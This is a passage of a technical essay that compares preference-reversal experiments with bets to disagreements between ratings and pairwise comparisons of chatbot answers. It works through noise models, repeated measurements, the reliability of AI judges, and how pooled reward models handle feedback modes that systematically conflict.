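If the P-bet is a 70% chance of $12 and the other bet is a 25% chance of $40, then L is a 25% chance of $12. For someone who cares only about average payoffs, the three bets are worth $8.40, $10 and $3, so the advantages over L are $5.40 and $7. This person picks the P-bet with probability 50% at α = 0, 44% (5.4/12.4) at α = 1 and 21% at α = 5. If one bet is at least as good as the other in every respect, the worse bet is L itself, so its advantage is zero and the person never picks it.

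The parameter α measures how consistent a person is, as β does in the Bradley-Terry rule. But α does not depend on the units of utility, because only the ratio of the two advantages matters.

The model derives the price of a bet from the probability that a person prefers a sure sum to the bet. This probability rises from 0 to 1 as the sum increases from zero to the prize, and the model uses it as the cumulative distribution of the price. The price a person states is one random draw from this distribution.

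For the same person at α = 1, the middle half of the prices runs from $5.25 to $10.50 for the P-bet and from $4 to $20 for the $-bet. The $-bet's prices are much more spread out even though the person has only one noise parameter. The $-bet gets the higher price about 60% of the time. Since the person chooses the P-bet 44% of the time, the model predicts many reversals, but only slightly more standard than nonstandard ones (about 26% versus 22%).

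### Sixty people and three procedures

Collins and James tested the model on 60 people who made 90 decisions each, one of which counted for real money. The five P-bets offered $12 with probabilities from 62% to 93%, and the five $-bets offered $40 with probabilities from 17% to 48%. The participants chose between the bets in each pair and valued bets in several ways.

The treatment that Collins and James call "project up" used the traditional procedure. People named the lowest price at which they would sell a bet, and the computer then drew a random price and bought the bet if the draw was high enough. This gives people a reason to name their true value.

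In "project down", people were shown a cash amount and named the chance of winning a larger prize that would be as good as the cash. Someone might name the chance of winning $12 that was as good as $8.40 in hand, and the chance of winning $40 that was as good as $10. The computer then slightly improved the bet they valued more and slightly worsened the other, and they later chose between the two. Choosing the $12 bet contradicts their earlier answers, which valued it at $8.40 and the $40 bet at $10.

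Collins and James fitted the model to each person separately, with one risk parameter ρ and one noise parameter α for the money valuations, probability valuations and choices together. This amounts to a common-reward assumption for each person. They then compared predicted and observed reversals, as shares of all the pairs:

| Treatment | Standard, predicted | Standard, observed | Nonstandard, predicted | Nonstandard, observed |
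|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project up (money) | 20.6% | 45.0% | 20.3% | 2.7% |
| Project down (probability) | 22.9% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 10.3% |
| Project right (probability) | 15.6% | 15.7% | 16.5% | 16.0% |

For money valuations, the fitted model predicted almost equal numbers of the two kinds of reversal, but the observed reversals went overwhelmingly one way. For probability valuations, the predictions were much closer to the observations. Collins and James conclude that noise accounts for the reversals in the probability tasks, and that asking for an answer in dollars adds the one-sided excess.

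The design accounts for part of the agreement in "project down". In four of the five pairs, the $-bet's cash amount was larger, so only standard reversals were possible, and in the fifth, only nonstandard ones were. The treatment therefore can't show whether reversals of a given pair are one-sided, though it does show fewer reversals overall.

"Project right" is a better test, because both kinds of reversal were possible in every pair and because Collins and James did not use its valuations to fit the model. People stated what chance of winning $80 would be as good as a given bet. The overall reversal rates match the predictions almost exactly, but the predictions for individual pairs contain errors. For the pair with a 70% chance of $42 and a 25% chance of $70, the model predicted a nonstandard reversal rate of 15.2%, but the actual rate was 35.0%. The model also rules out 34% of the answers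 in this treatment. For example, some people said they would need more than a 70% chance of $80 to match a 70% chance of a smaller prize.

If noise caused the one-sided reversals in "project up", consistent people should show little of the pattern. In the supplement to their paper, Collins and James split the 60 people by their fitted α. The less consistent half made standard reversals on 52.7% of pairs and nonstandard reversals on 6.7%. The more consistent half made fewer of both, 37.3% and 0.7%, but a larger share of their reversals were standard (56 of 57, among 150 pairs). The model had predicted 18.0% standard and 19.0% nonstandard for this half. So noise probably adds some reversals of both kinds, but it does not explain why nearly all of them go the same way.

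### Giving the prices their own error rate

Collins and James used a single α for all procedures, so their model might seem to need a separate error rate for each task. We can calculate these rates from the two-error model if we suppose that everyone truly prefers the P-bet, so that q = 1. The standard and nonstandard rates are then (1 − r)s = 0.450 and r(1 − s) = 0.027. Subtracting gives s − r = 0.423, and substituting this into the second equation gives r(0.577 − r) = 0.027. The solution with both error rates below one half is r = 0.051 and s = 0.474.

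The model now reproduces both reversal rates exactly, with choices wrong about 5% of the time and price orderings wrong about 47% of the time, almost as often as if they were random. In the pooled model's terms, σ would have to be about 11 times the difference between the two bets' true prices, so the prices would have almost no influence on the estimated preference.

Assuming that everyone prefers the P-bet is less extreme than it sounds, because these reversal rates allow few alternatives. If pricing is the noisier task, q, the share of people who prefer the P-bet, must be at least 94%, and people would have to choose the P-bet 94% to 95% of the time. If choosing is the noisier task, at least 94% must prefer the $-bet, choices must be nearly random, and people would have to choose the P-bet 47% to 48% of the time. If they chose it 60% of the time, no pair of error rates below one half would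 fit.

The prices themselves are evidence against a 47% error rate, which is nearly a coin toss. People also priced bets that differed only in the odds, such as a 93% and an 85% chance of $12. They put the higher price on the 85% chance only 25% of the time, although it is worth just 96 cents less on average. Across all such pairs of P-bets, they got the order wrong 10% to 28% of the time, so their prices contain far more information than a 47% error rate implies. A near-tie in value between a P-bet and a $-bet could also make the price order close to random, but then people's choices should have been inconsistent too.

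These ordering mistakes did not predict reversals either. In "project up", the number a person made had a correlation of −0.02 with their number of reversals. Money valuations contained fewer ordering mistakes than probability valuations, yet they disagreed with choices more often. Collins and James point out that two tasks can agree because people make similar mistakes in both. Agreement between feedback modes therefore does not prove that either one measures what people value.

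Collins and James also fitted the model separately to each person's money valuations, probability valuations and choices. If a person has one attitude to risk, the three estimates of ρ should be related. They were not:

| Procedures compared | Correlation of risk parameters | Correlation of noise parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Money and probability valuations | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Money valuations and choices | −0.03 | 0.38 |
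| Probability valuations and choices | −0.06 | 0.35 |

People who were noisy in one task tended to be noisy in the others, but people who seemed cautious in one task were no more likely to seem cautious in another. Estimates from so few answers are imprecise, which weakens correlations, but the noise estimates came from the same answers and still correlated. For a pooled model of feedback, this supports giving each person a general level of reliability with an adjustment for the mode. It also counts against the common-reward assumption, which requires preferences to carry over.

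The individual estimates in the supplement also show how a pooled fit can treat a disagreement between tasks as noise. Person 13 had a ρ of −1.11 in money valuations (strongly risk-seeking), 0.48 in probability valuations (risk-averse) and 0.02 in choices. This person was fairly consistent within each task, with values of α from 3.50 to 4.78, but the joint fit used a single ρ for all three tasks and gave an α of only 1.72. Of the 57 people with a full set of separate estimates, 22 had a lower α in the joint fit than in any of the separate fits. This may be partly an artefact, because fits to fewer answers tend to overstate consistency.

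### The case for noise

Noise still matters even though these models fail on money valuations. People sometimes change their minds when they face the same choice again, so any account of reversals needs a random component. Noise accounts also have the advantage of keeping a single preference, which both economists and reward-learning researchers want.

Economists have also found a flaw in the usual way of measuring reversals. Researchers often report separate reversal rates for people who chose the P-bet and people who chose the $-bet. Suppose everyone chooses by tossing a coin and prices the P-bet higher 12% of the time. Then 88% of those who chose the P-bet will reverse, and only 12% of those who chose the $-bet, even though the choices are unrelated to the prices. Braga recommends comparing the two kinds of reversal as shares of all pairs instead.

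This changes how to interpret Grether and Plott's famous conclusion that real payoffs made reversals stronger. They based it on the reversal rate among people who chose the P-bet, which went up. As a share of all pairs, standard reversals went down slightly.

Braga also examines a model in which people make no errors but their preferences fluctuate. Each person has a set of rankings of the bets and draws one at random for every decision. A choice between two bets uses one draw, while pricing them uses a separate draw for each. Suppose that a person values the P-bet at $1 and the $-bet at $2 on some days, and at $3 and $4 on others. This person always chooses the $-bet, but if the two kinds of day are equally common and each bet is priced on a separate random day, they will price the P-bet higher a quarter of the time.

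If the collection of rankings is unrestricted, this model can produce large differences between choices and prices. Someone who chooses the P-bet half the time could price it higher as rarely as 12.5% of the time. But this requires bizarre preferences, in which the value of a fairly safe bet varies across its whole possible range. Braga simulated smoother variation in people's attitude to risk, using pairs of bets like those in the best-known experiments. The probabilities of choosing the P-bet and of pricing it higher always differed by less than 20 percentage points, whereas in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment they differed by 39. Braga tentatively concludes that random preferences do not explain the phenomenon, but concedes that there is no agreed standard for which preferences are reasonable.

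Noise models have a better record with choices alone. Blavatskyy (2011), in *Stronger Utility*, compared five such models on data from 53 people who each faced 100 choices five times. One, a standard model, adds an error of constant spread to the difference in utility, as Thurstone's model does. Blavatskyy's new model shrinks the possible error when one bet is better in every respect, and it fitted significantly better than the standard model for 22 people and significantly worse for none. The 2009 model did at least as well as the new one. People often waver between bets that each have some advantage, but they chose a plainly worse bet only 24 times in 1,590. These results support the 2009 model's account of choices but don't test its account of prices, because the data include no prices.

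The psychologists Joseph Johnson and Jerome Busemeyer proposed another noise account in 2005. In their model, one random mental process produces both choices and prices, and reversals arise because the $-bet's value is more uncertain. Loomes and Pogrebna found evidence against a single process. Answers were regular within each task, but the two tasks seemed to evoke different ways of thinking.

Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, measured the randomness in each task directly. The two bets were a 70% chance of 24 yuan and a 25% chance of 80 yuan. People chose between them nine times, with other tasks in between. To value a bet, they compared it with a range of sure sums. For each sum, they could pay 0.10 yuan to pick the bet or the sum themselves, or let a computer pick at random for free. Someone with a clear preference should be willing to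 pay, so the range of sums over which people let the computer pick shows how unsure they were of the bet's value.

Shi and colleagues then simulated the experiment a million times. With one random process per person for both tasks, the simulations reproduced neither the number of reversals nor their one-sidedness. When they instead estimated the chance of choosing the P-bet from the repeated choices, and the chance of valuing it more highly from the ranges, the simulations reproduced both the number of reversals and their one-sidedness well.

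This does not support separate noise parameters, because the successful version gave each task more freedom than a separate noise parameter would. With one preference and two noise levels, a person who usually chooses the P-bet must also usually value it more highly. Separate estimates for each task allow the same person to usually choose the P-bet but usually value the $-bet more highly.

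## Repeated measurements: random error or stable disagreement

A researcher has to ask the same person several times in each mode to learn whether they usually choose the P-bet but usually value the $-bet more highly, because one choice and one pair of prices can conflict by chance. Replicates are repeated judgements of the same item or pair by the same person in the same mode. Averaging them removes random error but leaves any lasting difference between the modes.

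### What averaging removes

Suppose a person's rating of an item on one occasion is

y = a + b·r + d + error

Here r is the reward that explains the person's choices, and the error has standard deviation σ. The new term d is a stable shift that affects ratings of this item but not choices. A single rating can't separate d from the error. Averaging m ratings leaves d unchanged but reduces the variance of the random error to σ²/m. The spread of the m ratings around their average gives an estimate of σ that doesn't depend on r or d, so the analyst doesn't have to infer σ from how badly the ratings fit the choices.

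In the example from the opening section, A's reward exceeds B's by 1, and β, b and σ all equal 1. A person compares A and B n times and rates each item n times. The middle column below shows how often the majority of the comparisons and the average ratings favour different items. The right-hand column shows the same frequency when the choices are unchanged but a stable shift in the ratings puts B one point above A on average.

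| Answers of each kind (n) | Conflict, common reward | Conflict, stable shift in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 62% |
| 5 | 17% | 83% |
| 9 | 8% | 92% |
| 25 | 1% | 99% |

If a quarter of all pairs had such a shift, single answers would conflict on 44% of pairs. A common reward with σ = 2.1 would produce the same 44%, so single answers can't distinguish the two explanations. With 25 answers of each kind, the conflict rate would be about 25% with the shifts and 5% with the common reward.

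Repeated measurements can separate random error from stable disagreement only if their errors are independent. Someone who remembers giving an item a 4 may give it another 4 to be consistent, which makes the estimate of σ too small. A mood that lasts all afternoon looks like a stable difference between ratings and comparisons if the person rates in the afternoon and compares in the morning. Researchers therefore space out the repeats and mix ratings with comparisons.

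### Repeated choices and valuations of bets

Loomes and Pogrebna did this with bets. In their second experiment, the P-bet was an 80% chance of £12 and the $-bet a 25% chance of £50. Each of 184 people chose between the two bets eight times. They also chose between each bet and sure sums from £4 to £11, four times per sum, with other questions in between. From these choices the researchers estimated each bet's choice-based value, which is the sum at which a person would take the bet half the time.

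The same people also valued each bet directly four times, by moving a slider to the sum they found as good as the bet. The slider always started at zero, the instructions never mentioned buying or selling, and the valuations came in blocks between the choices. Loomes and Pogrebna wanted the two tasks to be as alike as possible, so that any remaining difference would be hard to attribute to framing.

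They needed a range of sure sums because a single sum can mislead. In one example, 100 people are indifferent between two bets and a sure sum, but waver over a wider range of sums for the $-bet. Each person chooses once between the bets and once between each bet and a somewhat higher sum. About 12 people will produce a cycle that looks like a classic reversal and only about three will produce the opposite cycle, although nobody has a stable inconsistency.

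The two ways of valuing the bets gave very different results:

| Source of the values | People who valued the $-bet higher | Mostly chose P-bet, valued $-bet higher | Mostly chose $-bet, valued P-bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated choices | 46 of 184 | 12 | 1 |
| Median of four direct valuations | 156 of 184 | 117 | 1 |

People's choices were largely consistent with each other. Reversals were rare, as in the first experiment, where 10 of 101 people reversed and the largest gap in the wrong direction was £1.50. When the same people valued the bets directly, nearly two-thirds contradicted their choices.

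Of the 117 people who made classic reversals, 102 had chosen the P-bet all eight times, which someone choosing at random would do with a probability of 1 in 256. Of those 102, 85 valued the $-bet at more than £12, the most the P-bet could pay. Their reversals are hard to explain as random error in a close choice.

Most people's valuations did vary, but not by enough to explain this. The standard deviation of a person's four valuations was typically £0.58 for the P-bet and £2.89 for the $-bet, so the average of four $-bet valuations would have an error of about £1.50. The mean value of the $-bet was £18.32 when people valued it directly and £6.55 when the researchers inferred it from choices, a gap of £11.77. For the P-bet, the gap was only £0.69.

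### What a free noise parameter would have to do

A pooled model with one reward per bet can fit these data by raising the noise in the valuations. Suppose a person always chooses the P-bet, but values it at £8, £9, £9 and £10, and values the $-bet at £19, £20, £20 and £21. The standard deviation within each set is about £0.70. If the model gives the P-bet the higher reward and requires valuations to rise with reward, it can do no better than predict £14.50 for both bets. Its σ must then be about £5.50, eight times the spread within each set. Almost all of that σ comes from the stable disagreement between the person's choices and valuations.

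Even an unlimited σ can't reproduce the group's behaviour. The 118 reversals are 64% of the sample, and two error rates below one half can't produce a reversal rate above 50%. Of the people in the sample, 144 chose the P-bet more often than not. If their valuations were pure noise, with either bet equally likely to be valued higher, about 72 of them, give or take six, would have valued the $-bet higher, but 117 did.

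One kind of noise could exceed this limit. Braga pointed out that careless valuations of a $-bet can be too high by more than they can be too low. But if someone named amounts at random between zero and £50, their valuations would have a standard deviation of about £14, nearly five times the typical figure for the $-bet. Ruling out this explanation required the repeated valuations.

Loomes and Pogrebna also looked at how people's answers correlated within and between modes. They had asked for direct valuations of the two bets from their first experiment as well, which gave them two similar $-bets and two similar P-bets. All the figures are rank correlations across people:

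| What people valued | Directly, for two similar bets or pairs | Directly and through choices, for the same bet or pair |
|---|---|---|
| $-bet | 0.915 | 0.165 |
| P-bet | 0.846 | 0.308 |
| Difference between $-bet and P-bet | 0.889 | 0.005 |

If both modes measured the same value with independent random errors, the correlation between them would be roughly the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability is the share of the variation between people that isn't random error. If the direct valuations have a reliability of 0.915, a correlation of 0.165 would require the choice-based values to have a reliability of about 3%. This is not credible, because each choice-based value rests on 32 choices, and even if a dozen of them were made at random, the resulting error would be only about 43 pence. People differed by far more than that, since 71% of choices favoured the $-bet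 over £4 and 15% still favoured it over £11.

A high correlation within a mode can come from habits in using the scale, since someone who likes large numbers will name them for both $-bets. The last row of the table partly corrects for this by using the difference between two bets, which cancels out a habit of adding a few pounds to everything. People who valued one $-bet far above its P-bet did the same with the other pair, but this tendency had no relation to how strongly their choices favoured the $-bet.

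So the valuations were stable, and they measured something that the choices did not. The experiment doesn't show whether a decision-maker should trust the valuations or the choices. Loomes and Pogrebna say they are "agnostic" about which answers reveal true preference. They use choices as the reference point because most formal theories of decision start from choices between two options. They describe direct valuations as too high only relative to that baseline. They argue that when answers vary from one occasion to the next, it is harder to call one kind of answer true and the other biased. A designer who finds a stable difference between ratings and comparisons therefore still has to decide which one a machine should learn from.

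### Ratings and rankings of chatbot answers

The best-known evidence that ratings and comparisons of text conflict is the 2023 study by Bansal and colleagues, which found the 59% disagreement rate cited in the opening section. They took 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot model. Thirteen people rated the 1,000 answers one at a time, and thirteen others compared the pairs. Four people judged each answer or pair, and the researchers combined three of the four judgements into a group verdict. They also had an AI model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, do both tasks on a much larger set.

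| Ratings against comparisons | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one mode only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite answers favoured | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ties account for about three-quarters of the human disagreements. They are common partly because a seven-point scale is coarse and about 80% of the answers scored above 4, which left few points to tell those answers apart.

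To interpret the 59%, we also need to know how often two sets of judgements in the same mode would disagree. Bansal and colleagues measured something close to this. They checked a fourth person's comparison against the majority of the other three, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, the ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63.1% of the time. The two calculations aren't quite alike, because a single person's verdict is noisier than a group's. Still, people who compared the answers agreed with each other about as often as the comparisons agreed with the ratings.

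They also asked people to score both answers in a pair from 1 to 7 while viewing them side by side. These scores implied a different order from the separate ratings on 58% of pairs, almost the same rate as for comparisons. Bansal and colleagues conclude that seeing two answers together changes which qualities people attend to. That may be right, but they did not collect a second round of separate ratings, which might have disagreed with the first just as often.

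The study lacked the repeated measurements needed to tell whether one person's ratings would keep contradicting that person's choices. No participant judged the same item twice or gave both choices and ratings. The four judgements per item came from different people, so the variation among them mixes differences in taste with random error.

The conflicts also tended to occur where random error would produce them, between answers with similar ratings. The ratings differed by 1.28 points on average when the ratings and comparisons favoured opposite answers, and by 1.58 when they favoured the same answer. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) similarly finds that AI models that judge answers give inconsistent verdicts mainly on close pairs. Reversals between bets were different, because many people strongly favoured one bet in their choices and the other in their valuations. Of the 127 people who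 chose the P-bet every time, 38 valued the $-bet at over £12 more.

Bansal and colleagues' better evidence for a stable difference comes from tests of two trained reward models. They trained one on GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons and the other on its ratings, which they first converted into comparisons so that both models learned from the same format. They used each model to pick the best of 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions. They then measured how often the picks beat a reference model's answers, once by comparison and once by rating.

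| Reward model trained on | Win rate by comparison | Win rate by rating |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 47.3% | 42.0% |
| Ratings, converted to comparisons | 45% | 46% |

Each reward model did better on the type of test that matched its training. Extra random error in one set of labels would have made that reward model worse on both tests, so it can't explain why the ranking reverses. The gaps are small, since each win rate has a standard error of about two points, but the same reversal appeared with a different reward model and with a different training method. These versions share much of their data, so they aren't independent confirmations, but they make a stable difference in GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements more likely than not. With human evaluators, the model trained on comparisons clearly won when judged by comparison (45.1% to 39.2%), and the two were nearly level when judged by rating.

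### Newer evidence from people

Later studies better show how much people's judgements of text vary. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had first called it slightly better.

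If a person picks their usual favourite with probability p each time, two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A match rate of 68% then gives p = 0.8, so one comparison in five goes against the person's own usual choice. If ratings were equally reliable, single ratings and comparisons would favour opposite answers 32% of the time even with no stable difference between them. In Bansal and colleagues' data, they did so for 34% of pairs without ties. Those verdicts combined three people's judgements and should have been less noisy than single judgements, so some stable difference may remain, but most of the conflict is expected from random error.

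Ties also cause disagreement within a single mode. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared the same 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a clear preference. When two of them both preferred one answer, they usually preferred the same one. A study that counts every tie as a conflict between modes therefore includes many cases where two people doing the same task would also have disagreed.

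The largest human dataset is probably the one in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which has 31,250 judgements of open-ended answers. It includes both comparisons and scores from 1 to 5, with 25 ratings for each rated answer. It could be used to test whether average scores and majority choices rank answers differently. It is less suited to testing whether an individual's ratings contradict that individual's choices, because the judgements come from many people. In the three-day retest, the same people repeated their judgements, but only in one mode.

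The gap exists partly because repeated comparisons take a long time. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), graduate-level researchers took an average of 10.4 minutes to compare two answers of similar quality. At that rate, comparing one pair eight times, as each person did with the two bets, would take almost an hour and a half, not counting any ratings.

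### AI judges that both score and compare

Developers now often use AI judges, which are language models that score or compare other models' answers. These judges are convenient for this kind of test because they have no memory of earlier calls and researchers can repeat a question cheaply.

Feng and colleagues tested 13 AI judges on 650 questions with six answers each. Each judge scored every answer twice, and the researchers checked whether the answer with the higher average score also won the direct comparison. It won in 46% to 78% of pairs, depending on the judge, when the answers came from models of very different ability, and in 20% to 42% when all six came from one model.

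Two unrelated rankings without ties would match half the time, so rates below 50% can't come from random error alone. The most likely cause is again ties, since averaging two scores on a coarse scale often gives similar answers the same result. Noise in the comparisons doesn't fully explain the low rates either. On the harder set, Gemini-2.5-Pro's verdict changed for 25% of pairs when the answers swapped places, the lowest rate of any judge, yet its scores and comparisons matched on only 32.5% of pairs. GPT-5-Chat's verdict changed for 44%, but its scores and comparisons matched on 41.5%, the highest rate of any judge.

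Feng and colleagues suspect that judges change their criteria depending on which answers they see. When a judge first wrote one set of criteria for each question and applied it to every pair, its verdicts changed 16% less often when the order of the answers was swapped. Shifting criteria could create a stable difference between scores and comparisons, because a judge that scores one answer at a time doesn't see the contrast between answers that draws attention to a particular quality.

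Coarse scores are easier to fix. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that scores crowd together, with some judges giving averages between 7 and 8 out of 10 even to answers that had lost a comparison. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) replaced the single score with an average over all possible scores, weighted by how likely the judge was to give each one. The result is close to asking for the score many times and averaging. They also moved from a 5-point to a 100-point scale. Conflicts between scores and comparisons fell from 23.3% to 14.9% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B and from 28.0% to 22.6% for GPT-4o.

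More than a third of the first judge's conflicts therefore came from the scoring method. Wang and colleagues recorded a tie whenever a comparison changed with the order of the answers. The remaining 14.9% is not an estimate of stable reversals, because a tie counts as a conflict if the scores differ at all, and finely graded scores nearly always do.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) has the design closest to that of the betting experiment. Two AI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each and scored every answer 50 times. On average, 13.6% of comparisons went against the judge's most common verdict for that pair. The rate was zero for some pairs and 56% for one; it could exceed 50% because judges could also call a tie. The average gap between the two answers' mean scores was 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan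 calls it a paradox that judges pick winners even when their own scores for the two answers are almost the same.

The repeated measurements suggest a simpler explanation, that the comparisons may be more precise than the scores, which is a difference separate noise parameters are meant to handle. Repeated scores of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60, so the difference between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of about 0.12. Noise alone would produce an average gap of about 0.10, and both observed gaps are larger. Yagubyan's significance test checks whether one model's answers scored higher across all 29 questions, so it would detect no difference if each model scored clearly higher on half of them. With a true gap of 0.36, a single pair of scores would give the right order about two-thirds of the time, while the judges' comparisons matched their majority verdict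 86% of the time.

To find stable reversals in these data, one would count the pairs in which the answer that usually won had the lower average score. Yagubyan's measure uses the absolute value of the score gap, which discards its direction.

The experiment also shows that a stable difference between modes needs a second baseline. When Yagubyan rewrote the comparison prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Both prompts asked for comparisons, so the mode was the same. If a scoring prompt and a comparison prompt disagree that often, the wording could be responsible. A researcher who wants to blame the mode should show that the disagreement between modes exceeds the disagreement between two wordings of the same mode. (Both judges are also small models from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones.)

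The most direct evidence of a systematic difference comes from *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), which added features to answers that AI judges favor but that don't make the answers better. These features flipped about 35% of the judges' comparisons and only 9% of their absolute scores. Coarse scores may have hidden some small shifts. But if the features had raised one common reward, they should have changed the order of the answers in both modes, and noisier scores should have flipped more often. A gap this large suggests that the features influence a judge more when it sees two answers together. This contradicts a common-reward model in a predictable direction, and a model with a low σ for comparisons would learn to reward these features.

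### From lotteries to text

The size and direction of the betting result don't carry over to ratings of text. Someone scoring a chatbot's answer from 1 to 7 has no equivalent of a cash prize to start from, and even for bets, Lichtenstein and Slovic had found that ratings resembled choices rather than prices. Loomes and Pogrebna also let people answer to the nearest 10 pence, so ties were not the main issue. Each experiment rested mainly on one pair of bets, and the fact that 64% of people contradicted themselves about £12 and £50 is no reason to expect the same rate for chatbot answers.

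The betting experiment shows that people can give steady answers in each of two modes and still have the two sets of answers conflict, even when researchers try to make the tasks alike. For text, the conflict could arise differently, because people may apply different standards when they rate than when they compare, as Bansal and colleagues' annotators seemed to do. Distracting features also had more influence on AI judges' comparisons than on their scores.

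A stable difference between scores and comparisons is likely for AI judges in at least some settings. It is plausible for people judging text, but the published disagreement rates are weak evidence for it, because ties and ordinary inconsistency could account for most of them. A modest human study could test this much better. For example, 50 people could each judge ten pairs of short answers over several days, comparing each pair five times and rating each answer five times. This would produce 7,500 judgements, not many more than the 6,000 that Bansal and colleagues collected.

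## What pooled models learn when the disagreement is systematic

Until someone runs a study like that, designers who pool ratings and comparisons of text are relying on an argument about what happens as data accumulate. Papers seldom spell it out, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Every feedback mode reports the same reward.
2. The errors in people's answers are independent of one another and unrelated to the features of the items.
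3. The noise level is constant within each mode.

Therefore, if the model estimates a noise level for each mode, the pooled estimate approaches the true reward as the data grow.

The conclusion follows from the premises, except for the unit and zero point of reward, which must be set by convention. Baur and colleagues rely on this reasoning in their pooled method, MAVRL. But each premise can fail, and each failure causes a different problem.

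### One pair, two confident answers

Suppose comparisons give an estimate of +1 for the reward difference between A and B, with a standard error of 0.2, and ratings give an estimate of −1, with a standard error of 0.1. If β, b and σ all equal 1, about 127 comparisons, of which A won 93, and 200 ratings of each item would produce these estimates.

A pooled model weights each estimate by one over its squared standard error, which is 25 for the choices and 100 for the ratings. The weighted average is (25 − 100)/125 = −0.6, and its standard error is 1/√125, or 0.09. (Fitting the Bradley-Terry rule exactly gives −0.54, with almost the same standard error.)

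The model places the difference between about −0.78 and −0.42 with high confidence, but neither the choices nor the ratings support this range. The estimate from choices is eight of its own standard errors above the midpoint of −0.6, and the estimate from ratings is four of its own below it. The two estimates differ by 2, which is nine standard errors of that difference.

The standard error of 0.09 does not reflect the disagreement between the modes, because it depends only on how precise each mode is. It would have been the same if the estimates from both modes had been +1. A hundred times as much data would shrink it to 0.009 and leave the pooled estimate at −0.6.

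The likelihood reveals the poor fit, since the pooled value makes the data about e⁴⁰ times less probable than two separate values would. But a Bayesian analysis rescales the probabilities of the candidate rewards to sum to one, which hides how badly all of them fit. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) point out this problem in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*. They argue that when two sources conflict like this, at least one of the methods is "confidently" wrong, and a robot should become less certain.

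One of their examples shows what the false confidence can do. An assistant has to book a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest flight but has usually booked cheap ones. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. Her words imply that an hour matters nine times as much as a dollar, but her bookings imply that a dollar matters nine times as much as an hour.

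One baseline in the paper treats both sources as noisy readings of a single true set of weights. With the paper's noise setting of 1, it gives an hour and a dollar equal weight on average. It then assigns a 92% probability to the $2 flight being best and nearly all the rest to the $6 flight. The $1 and $9 flights, the two that the sources favour, together get a probability of about 1 in 250,000. Alice may well want a compromise, but two conflicting sources are a poor reason to be sure of it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the assistant should continue to treat all four flights as possible and ask her.

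### Where the misfit goes

So far the noise levels have been fixed. If the program fits them too, the conflict may show up as greater uncertainty, depending on the data.

For any given rewards, the σ² that makes the ratings most probable is the average squared difference between the ratings and the model's predictions. This formula treats a careless slip and a lasting disagreement the same way.

Neural networks that learn several tasks at once often have a separate noise parameter for each task. In *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (2017), a network labels the contents of an image, separates the objects and estimates depth. It learns the noise parameters, and tasks with more noise count for less. The final weights were about 23 to 0.22 to 1. The fitted noise typically fell during training as the network's errors shrank. The images hadn't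 become any less noisy, so the parameters must partly have reflected the network's own errors.

*Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning* (Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for a task scored by absolute error, the best noise parameter equals the task's average error, so a task with twice the error gets half the weight. It also gives a toy example in which the learned noise depends on the complexity of the model as well as the noise in the data. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows a benefit of the method, which is that optimal noise parameters cancel out a change of units, such as measuring depth in centimetres instead of metres. But the parameters can't be used to distinguish a difference in units or noise from a difference in what the tasks measure.

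With feedback data, repeated judgments of the same pair can keep the misfit visible. Suppose the conflicting pair is one of ten, each with the same amount of data, and the two modes agree on +1 for the other nine. Fitting β and σ along with the rewards gives σ = 1.00 and β = 0.87. The repeated ratings keep σ from shifting much because most of their spread is random error, and the nine other pairs keep β from shifting much. The model still gets the conflicting pair wrong, with an estimated reward difference of −0.60, but checking its predictions against the data reveals the error. It predicts that A wins 37% of the comparisons, and A won 73%.

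Without repeated ratings of the same items, a pooled model counts systematic disagreement between ratings and choices as rating noise. Suppose many comparisons have determined the rewards, and each item has a single rating. The ratings contain random error with a standard deviation of 1, plus a stable shift for each item with a standard deviation of 2. The fitted σ is √(1 + 4), or about 2.24, so the ratings get a fifth of the weight that their random error alone would justify. The raters would give much the same scores if they rated the items again, but single ratings can't show this, so the model treats them as very noisy.

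### Which mode loses

In that example the ratings lost because there were enough comparisons to fix the rewards. The outcome can easily go the other way.

Take the conflicting pair by itself again, and let the program choose any σ and any β of at least 0. It has two ways to resolve the conflict:

- It can follow the ratings, with a difference of −1, and set β to 0. The choices then count as coin tosses. This lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.11 for each comparison.
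- It can follow the choices by putting A barely above B and making β enormous, so that a tiny difference in reward still predicts 73% wins. The ratings' preference for B then counts as noise, and σ rises to 1.12. This lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.11 for each rating.

The two costs are almost equal here, so the mode with fewer answers loses. With 127 comparisons and 400 ratings, the program sets β to 0 and treats A's 93 wins as luck, although a fair coin would do that well less than once in ten million tries. With 300 more comparisons, won in the same proportion, the program would rank A above B instead. Neither mode would have changed its answer. (A program that allowed negative values of β could fit both modes perfectly, by concluding that people prefer the worse item.)

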